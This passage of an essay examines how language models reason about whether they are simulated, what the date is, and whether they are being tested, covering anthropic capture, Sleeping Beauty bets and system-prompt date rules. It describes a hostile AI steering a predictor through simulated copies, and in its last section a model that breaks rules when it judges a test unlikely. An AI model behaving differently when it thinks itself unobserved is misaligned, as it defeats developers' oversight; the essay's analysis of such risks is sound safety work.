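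Weatherson's first reason gives little help to someone in doubt. If seeing a real dagger is different evidence from seeing a simulated one, humans have evidence that Sims lack, but Sims can't tell that they lack it. A Sim who followed Rat's reasoning would be just as confident as Rat, but wrong. This problem is serious when the simulation is perfect. But telling a text-only run of the model from a human reader doesn't require a disputed theory of evidence, because the run's input differs from a reader's experience in ways that anyone can describe. For example, the run never has a field of vision, which a reader in 1930 would nearly always have.

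### Evidence from inside the simulation

Birch's own objection is that Bostrom is selectively sceptical about evidence. Bostrom relies on physics to show how powerful computers could become, so he treats scientific evidence as good. But his indifference principle applies only if people have no evidence about whether they are physical, not even from looking at their own hands. Birch finds it hard to see how someone could have good evidence about planet-sized computers but none about whether they have hands.

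If we are simulated, the physics we have studied may be only the simulation's physics. Bostrom could then fall back on the weaker claim that either we are simulated or one of his three alternatives is true. Birch argues that this claim no longer tells anyone how confident to be. He changes the DNA example so that only people without the sequence are reliably told how common it is. Someone who hears "60%" can't simply be 60% confident that she has the sequence, because if she does have it, the figure may be wrong.

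Birch also considers the suggestion that real computers can do at least as much as simulated ones, since a real machine must be running the simulation. This is a reasonable inference about computers that exist in our world. It gives less support to claims about a planet-sized computer, because nobody here has built one and a simulator might never have had to run it.

A mind with only the knowledge of 1930 would find Bostrom's argument harder to make. Its physics would include no estimate of what a planet-sized computer could do, so it would have little reason to think *N* was large. Something like the simulation hypothesis is true of a vintage model's 1930 character, but most of the evidence for taking the hypothesis seriously comes from after the model's training text ends.

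### Anthropic capture

The possibility of simulation could also affect what a model predicts. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a predictor of what "cameras" will record. The cameras are the whole process that turns events into training text, from people writing to software collecting and filtering their pages. The model treats a prompt as an observation, infers what kind of world would have produced it, and predicts what text would come next in that world.

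One use they consider is to describe to the model an alternative past without advanced AI and have it predict what researchers there would discover. They point out that the model must know it is not in that past. Otherwise, it might act as though its predictions could influence the events it is predicting.

Anthropic capture occurs when a predictor comes to believe that a simulation is producing its data. The predictor would then try to predict what the simulator will show next, such as a sudden change in the world that no physical process would cause. A hostile AI in the future could exploit this by simulating the predictor many times with the same inputs. If it ran 99 simulations for each real use and followed the prompt with the same false event every time, a predictor that thought it was equally likely to be in any of the 100 runs would give that event a 99% probability. People in the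 real world would then receive a prediction that the hostile AI had chosen, even though it had never tampered with their model.

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In one, the predictor starts with a high probability that its data are simulated, so it makes such predictions whatever the prompt contains. In the other, an unlikely prompt raises the probability it assigns to simulation. For example, researchers might describe a world in which a random number generator happened to produce exactly the number they needed. Suppose this has a one in a million chance of happening in reality but a one in 100 chance in a simulation, where someone could have arranged it. A predictor that started with a one in 10,000 probability of simulation would then raise it to about 50%.

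The danger depends on how the predictor represents its cameras. A predictor that represents only the physical process that actually collected its data has no reason to predict what simulated cameras would record, but one that considers every process that could have produced the same data will include simulations. The first approach is safe only if the model represents the actual process correctly, and a vintage model could easily get it wrong. For example, it might treat its text as coming straight from the printing presses of 1930 and leave out the people who selected and scanned the pages decades later.

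### Why the baseline is hard to change

One remedy is to avoid unlikely prompts. In the random number example, observing an event with a one in 100 chance in both reality and a simulation would leave the probability of simulation at one in 10,000. But unlikely prompts are often useful, because researchers want predictions about worlds that differ from their own. The probability of simulation therefore limits how unusual a prompt they can safely use.

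Hubinger and colleagues face a similar limit because a hostile AI might already control the world described in the prompt. Setting the prompt in the past makes this less likely, since such an AI is less likely to have existed then. It does not make a simulation less likely, because anyone who could simulate 2026 could presumably simulate 1930 too. Any other evidence in the prompt could also appear in a simulation.

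They also consider changing the predictor. It might never represent the simulation hypothesis, since doing so would not improve its performance in training. But if training produced a very general method of searching for explanations, the hypothesis would come up anyway. The predictor might also consider the hypothesis and refuse to act on it, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail. They think this would probably require something more like an agent with its own aims, which they are trying to avoid by using a predictor. They would prefer to ensure that the model has the narrow, physical view of its cameras, but they think being confident of this would probably require tools for inspecting what the model computes internally.

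Later writers have mostly debated whether the argument works in theory. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* applies it to anyone facing a rare, pivotal decision. Simulators might create millions of copies of such a person, which would take little compute if they simulated only what each copy observes. If they didn't interfere until after the decision, the person's uneventful past would not be evidence against being in a simulation.

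*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* discusses Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every program that could have generated the data and gives shorter ones more weight. The method does not start out expecting that it is running on a computer in the world it predicts. The essay treats this as a mistake that gives Christiano's argument some support, but its author still has many reservations.

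Bostrom had earlier used "anthropic capture" in another sense, to describe an AI with modest goals that behaves in ways it expects possible simulators to reward. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) builds on that idea and proposes giving AI systems a worldview in which they live in a simulation that their creator runs to prepare them for work outside it. The worldview includes this purpose because believing in a simulation does not necessarily improve behaviour. For example, the economist Robin Hanson, whom the paper cites, argued that people who might be simulated should, other things being equal, care less about others and try to be more entertaining.

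No published experiment seems to have shown anthropic capture in a trained model, and Hubinger and colleagues offer only an argument for it. Gemini's belief that real news was simulated comes closest, but Gemini usually went on to give a reasonable answer, and nobody showed that it was predicting what a simulator would do. An experimenter could give a pretrained model a series of increasingly unlikely events and measure whether it expected someone to intervene from outside the world. The results would need careful interpretation because improbable coincidences are also common in novels, so a model that predicted a strange intervention after one might only have inferred that it was reading fiction.

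## Answering and acting without knowing the date

An AI often has to answer a question about the date before anyone has worked out how probable each date is. Which year is the best answer then depends on how answers are scored as well as on the evidence.

### Scoring a guess at the year

The retirement example has 100 million runs in year 1 and a 50% chance of 300 million more in year 2. Suppose every undated run has to name one of the two years and, since the runs are identical, they all give the same answer.

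| Answer | Correct if the model is retired early | Correct if it is kept | Average number correct | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Year 1" | 100 million of 100 million | 100 million of 400 million | 100 million | 0.625 |
| "Year 2" | None of 100 million | 300 million of 400 million | 150 million | 0.375 |

Answering "year 2" produces more correct answers on average, but answering "year 1" produces a higher share of correct answers when averaged across possible worlds. These average shares equal the probabilities that SSA gives the two years. Dividing the average number of correct answers for each year by 250 million, the average number of runs, gives SIA's probabilities of 0.4 for year 1 and 0.6 for year 2.

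The same choice arises if each run states a probability for year 1 instead of naming a year. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the truth, which is 1 if it is year 1 and 0 otherwise. Stating 0.4 then minimizes the expected total penalty, while stating 0.625 minimizes the expected average penalty per world.

For an assistant, the total number of correct answers seems more important than the percentage, since each wrong answer misleads another user. That favours answering "year 2". A magazine that ranked models by their percentage of correct answers would give a model with 100 million runs the same weight as one with 400 million, so a model built to do well in the ranking should answer "year 1".

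### Bets in Sleeping Beauty

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, turns the Sleeping Beauty puzzle into a bet. Each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she pays £*x*, she loses £*x* once after heads and gains £(1 − *x*) twice after tails. Her expected gain is:

- Adding up the gains: ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = 1 − 3*x*/2, so she should buy below £2/3.
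- Averaging the gains over the wakings in each world: ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x*, so she should buy below £1/2.

The first price suits a "thirder", who gives heads a probability of 1/3, and the second suits a "halfer", who gives it 1/2. But Beauty can calculate both prices using only the odds of a fair coin. An undated run in the retirement example can price a coupon that pays £1 in year 2 in the same way. The run should pay up to 60p for the coupon if it adds up the gains of all the runs, and up to 37.5p if it averages them.

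This may be why the two camps can agree on what to do. The forum post *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty* criticizes the thirder's reasoning but says that thirders and their opponents will accept the same bets under any given payment scheme.

Philosophers have also tried to settle the puzzle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person accepts one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a halfer makes two kinds of bet, both at even odds. She bets £15 on tails on Sunday, then £10 on heads each time she wakes. If the coin lands heads, she loses £15 and wins £10. If it lands tails, she wins £15 and loses £10 twice. She ends up £5 poorer either way.

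This seems to favour thirders, but *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* points out that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against a thirder too, and argues that being vulnerable to one doesn't make a halfer irrational. Armstrong objects that Dutch book arguments assume something about how much Beauty, at one waking, cares about money she wins or loses at the other. If she didn't care on Monday what happened to her on Tuesday, she would have no reason to add the two losses together.

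Her price also depends on whether she takes into account her choice at the other waking. Under causal decision theory, she considers only what her choice causes, so she counts one coupon at a time. Under evidential decision theory, she also considers what her choice indicates. If she buys now, she almost certainly buys at the other waking too, so she counts both coupons after tails.

| Beauty's view | Highest price with causal decision theory | Highest price with evidential decision theory |
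|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 50p | 67p |
| Thirder | 67p | 80p |

The price that maximizes her total winnings is 67p. The evidential thirder effectively counts the extra waking twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff, so she would buy at 75p and lose an average of 12.5p per experiment. Since a causal thirder and an evidential halfer pay the same price, no one can infer from Beauty's bets alone what probability she gives to heads.

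*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) examines games in which the payoffs from separate decisions add up. In these games, a thirder who uses causal decision theory always maximizes her expected total, but a halfer sometimes doesn't. Other games are less favourable to thirders. In one of them, according to its designer, a thirder chooses wrongly whether she uses causal or evidential decision theory.

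In *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025), Beauty bets a fraction *a* of her wealth on tails at even odds each time she wakes, so each result changes the size of her next stake. Her expected logarithmic growth per experiment is log(1 + *a*) + ½ log(1 − *a*). This is highest when *a* is one third, the same fraction that a gambler should bet on a coin known to land tails two times in three.

### One policy for every linked run

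Armstrong proposes choosing an action without first working out the probability of heads or of the date. An agent needs the ordinary odds, such as those of the coin, its goals, and some way of telling which other agents will decide as it does. It then chooses the policy with the best expected result when all of them follow it. On Sunday, a Beauty who wanted to raise money for a cause would want to buy at any price below £2/3 each time she woke, so she should do that when she wakes.

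In anthropic decision theory, a linking is a restriction on the agents' possible joint decisions, such as "we will both choose the same." A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever the agents believe it. For two identical agents, "we will both choose the same" is self-confirming, but "we will choose differently" is not, because they choose alike even when both believe they won't. An agent following the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would adopt it too, then maximizes expected utility using the ordinary odds.

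Runs of one model with the same prompt fit this theory well, because they all have the same probability of giving any particular reply. The model can therefore choose the reply that would be best if every run with that prompt gave it. If the prompt arrives 2 million times in year 1 and 1 million times in year 2, and every correct answer is equally useful, the best policy is to answer "year 1". In the retirement example, the model should answer "year 2" to help as many users as possible.

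The theory also explains the Doomsday argument in terms of preferences. Suppose every run in year 1 has been told the year and can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the developer retires the model early. A run that values the total gain across all runs should pay up to 50p, while one that values the average gain per run over the whole history should pay up to 80p. The second price matches SSA's strange 80% confidence in early retirement, but it comes from the run's preferences rather than an unusual prediction. The run gives money less weight if the model stays in service, because there are then four times as many runs to average over.

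Armstrong treats the Presumptuous Philosopher similarly. A selfish philosopher should accept only even odds on the larger universe, but one who cares about everybody's total winnings should accept enormous odds. This is because, if he is right, a vast number of copies of him win the same bet.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), which studies players who forget their earlier moves, also argues that judging a policy from before the start suits AI agents better than calculating from the current situation onwards. A player who starts from the current situation may also need beliefs about how she reached a point that her own strategy would never lead to.

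Sometimes the best shared policy is random. Suppose a program calls a model once a day to check a tenth of a company's files, without giving it the date or any record of earlier checks. If the model always picks the same tenth, it never checks the other nine tenths. If it picks a tenth at random each day, it will have checked about 65% of the files after 10 days and 96% after 30. With the date, it could rotate through all of them in 10 days. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) likewise says that agents with imperfect recall generally need randomness. It also proves that the best policy can be very hard to compute.

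There are several objections to Armstrong's theory:

- **It depends on the agent's goals.** A model may have no settled view on whether to add up or average the benefits to its users. Averaging also brings back the problem of the reference class. If Beauty averages over ten other people as well as her own wakings, her highest price rises from 50p to about 65p, and with more people it approaches 67p.
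- **A causal decision theorist can reject the linking.** One run's reply doesn't cause another's. Armstrong answers that even a causal decision theorist would want future copies to follow such a policy, but wanting others to follow it is different from having a reason to follow it oneself.
- **Prompts are rarely identical.** A different name or a misspelling can change the reply. Armstrong allows for agents that differ, but leaves out cases in which they will only probably decide alike, and he assumes a fair way of dividing the gains between them.
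- **People sometimes want the probability.** A user who asks how likely it is to be 2027 wants a number, and the theory provides one only after someone has chosen how to score it.

Armstrong claims only that agents can gain by following his theory, not that it is the ideal one. In practice, the developer sets most of the policy. It can use training and standing instructions to plan for all of a model's runs, much as Beauty can plan on Sunday for her later wakings.

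### Three questions that depend on the date

A model that doesn't know the date can give its best guess and explain it, ask the user, or look the date up if it has a suitable tool. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause outweighs the trouble of checking.

**What year is it?** Asking the user is pointless, since the user wants to know. A clock or a web search usually settles the question with little effort. Without either, the model in the earlier example, whose data end in January 2026 and which is used evenly over the 18 months from July 2026, should answer 2027 and explain its reasoning. It might say that it has no clock, that its data end in early 2026, and that people normally use models for a year or more after that. The user then knows not to rely on the answer for anything important. A bare "2027" would be wrong in a third of runs,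 and the user would have no warning.

**How old is someone?** Suppose a user asks this model the age of a person born on 15 June 1990. If the model treats the end of its data as the present, it will answer 35, which is wrong throughout its service because the person turns 36 two weeks before release. If it subtracts 1990 from 2027, its best guess at the year, it will answer 37, which is right for only 36% of runs. The best single answer is 36, which is right for the other 64%. The model should therefore work out the person's age on each possible date and add up the probabilities for each age, instead of choosing the most likely year first.

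A better reply is that the person is 36 until they turn 37 on 15 June 2027. Every run can give this answer and be right. If a form needs a single number, the AI should ask the user for today's date. If a wrong age on a pension application took two hours to correct, a 36% chance of error would waste 43 minutes on average, while answering the question would take a few seconds.

A wrong guess at the date can do much more harm when the question is about medicine. A baby born on 1 January 2026 would be six months old when the example model came out and two years old when it was withdrawn. In the later prompts reproduced in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), from 30 October and 9 November, Anthropic tells the model to ask for a child's age and weight if it has neither, and to look up the product's label when it can search. If it can't find the label, it should not give a dose from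 memory. These rules prevent a dosing error caused by a wrong guess at the date, though they aren't about dates.

**Did this event happen?** If a model doesn't remember an event that a user mentions, that is evidence against the event only if the model would probably have read about it. Suppose half of the surprising events that users mention are real. If the model remembers 95% of real events from a well-covered period, not remembering an event from that period lowers the probability that it happened from 50% to about 5%. If the model remembers only 40% of real events from the last months of its data, the probability for an event from those months falls to about 38%. For an event after the training cutoff, the probability stays at 50%, because the model wouldn't remember the event whether or not it happened.

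Hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), the model's data ended in September 2024, 16 months before the raid, so it had no grounds for a denial. The search service Perplexity also denied the story and suggested that it probably came from misinformation. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google did not make this mistake.

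Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, and it searched the web and answered correctly. CJR concludes that the software that decides when to search was more to blame than old data. Searching takes time and computing power, so companies don't have their chatbots search for every question. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had marked the question as likely fraud, which may have led the system to put less effort into the answer.

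Asking the user when an unfamiliar event happened can show whether it falls after the model's training cutoff, but not whether it is real. A search can usually show whether it is real, provided the model accepts the results. Without a search, the model should say that the event may have happened after its training cutoff and that it can't confirm or deny it. A false denial can do more harm than admitting ignorance because, as CJR argues, it may convince users that someone has deceived them.

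### What Anthropic tells its models

Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026 and still in force in August, gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff. In it, Anthropic tells the model to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if they were talking to someone on the current date, which software fills in. This wording separates the cutoff from the current date.

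When asked about current officeholders, the model should give the latest information it has, say that it may be out of date, and suggest a web search. It should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after its training cutoff that it can't check. It should mention the cutoff only when it is relevant, so that a user who asks for a recipe doesn't have to read a warning about the date.

The same prompt supplies news from after the cutoff, including the notice about the suspension of two Claude models in June. Willison (2026) describes this notice as a way to prevent wrong answers about the export controls. Anthropic tells the model to confirm the suspension if asked, and to check for newer information if it can, in case the situation has changed since the notice. This is consistent with the rule against confirming events after the cutoff, because the notice is evidence of the suspension.

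Anthropic has corrected an individual fact this way before. Willison reports that the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and gave the date of his inauguration. Without that line, the model would deny that he was president, partly because it had learned that his claim to have won the 2020 election was false. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, whose reliable cutoff was January 2026.

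Such notes can become outdated too. In July, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5 prompt that a system for redirecting some users' questions to Opus 5 was "very recent". It updated the list of models in the versions of 30 October and 9 November but left those words unchanged. A model that took them literally in November would date the system's introduction months too late. Including the date of introduction in the prompt would have avoided this.

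The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 has similar rules, with a cutoff at the end of June 2026. Anthropic also tells that model to say it doesn't know a fact when it has no real basis for an answer. This rule shouldn't stop the model from estimating the year, because the cutoff and typical service periods provide a basis for the estimate.

These instructions apply to only some runs. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the published texts are used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use different versions. Prompt updates for Anthropic's website and apps don't apply to outside programs that call the models through its API. If those programs don't supply the date, the model has to rely on what it learned in training, and the published rules give little guidance on estimating it.

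### Behaving alike in tests and real use

A model that can't tell a test from real use has to follow the same policy in both, so it should choose the policy that works best across them. For example, suppose a prompt gives the date as 1 March 2027, and in 5% of such prompts the date is staged for a test. Accepting the date gives users a correct answer in the other 95%, and is usually what the tester wants too.

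In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study a related argument using Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or both it and a clear box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted the agent would take only that box. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent may be the simulation, and in that case its choice determines whether the money goes into the box. With a 50% chance of being the simulation, taking only the closed box is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both.

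A developer testing a model before release is in a similar position to the predictor. The model's behaviour in the test affects whether people use it, so even a model that considers only the effects of its choices has a reason to take the test seriously.

The exact probability of being in a test may not matter much. In another version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor simulates the agent only half the time and otherwise fills the box at random. A halfer then puts the chance of being the simulation at 1/4 and a thirder puts it at 1/3, but the prize is so large that both should take only the closed box.

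A model should behave the same way in tests and in real use, but not by treating everything as a test. Suppose the same request to delete files reaches 999 test systems and one real company. If refusing wastes a minute of each tester's time, the testers lose less than 17 hours in total. If the company would lose 1,000 hours of work when its files are deleted, the model should refuse every time, even though each request has a 99.9% chance of being part of a test.

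The argument doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Suppose a model would gain something by breaking its developers' rules in real use, but would lose nine times as much if it were caught doing so in a test. Behaving well is then its better choice only if it puts the probability of a test above 10%. A clue that lowered its estimate from 20% to 5% would lead it to misbehave.

The argument fails when the model can reliably tell tests from use, because it can then behave differently in each. For example, a model trained on text from 2024 can rule out a stated date in 2005, so uncertainty gives it no reason to behave as it would with a believable date. It would need another reason to be consistent, such as a commitment to letting its developers see how it normally behaves. Van Adrichem and colleagues note that people can also make a model's behaviour depend on the year it perceives.

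Even a model that can't tell whether it is in a simulation may not find the best policy by treating itself as possibly simulated. Cooper and colleagues show that this approach can fail when the predictor responds abruptly to a tiny change in the agent's policy. A tester who runs a fixed number of trials responds gradually, because a slightly higher failure rate only slightly raises the chance of seeing a failure. A tester would respond abruptly if they could read the exact failure rate from the weights and blocked release above a strict limit. In some cases where the predictor responds abruptly, no reasonable way of assigning probabilities to being the simulation will always lead a causal decision theorist to the best policy.
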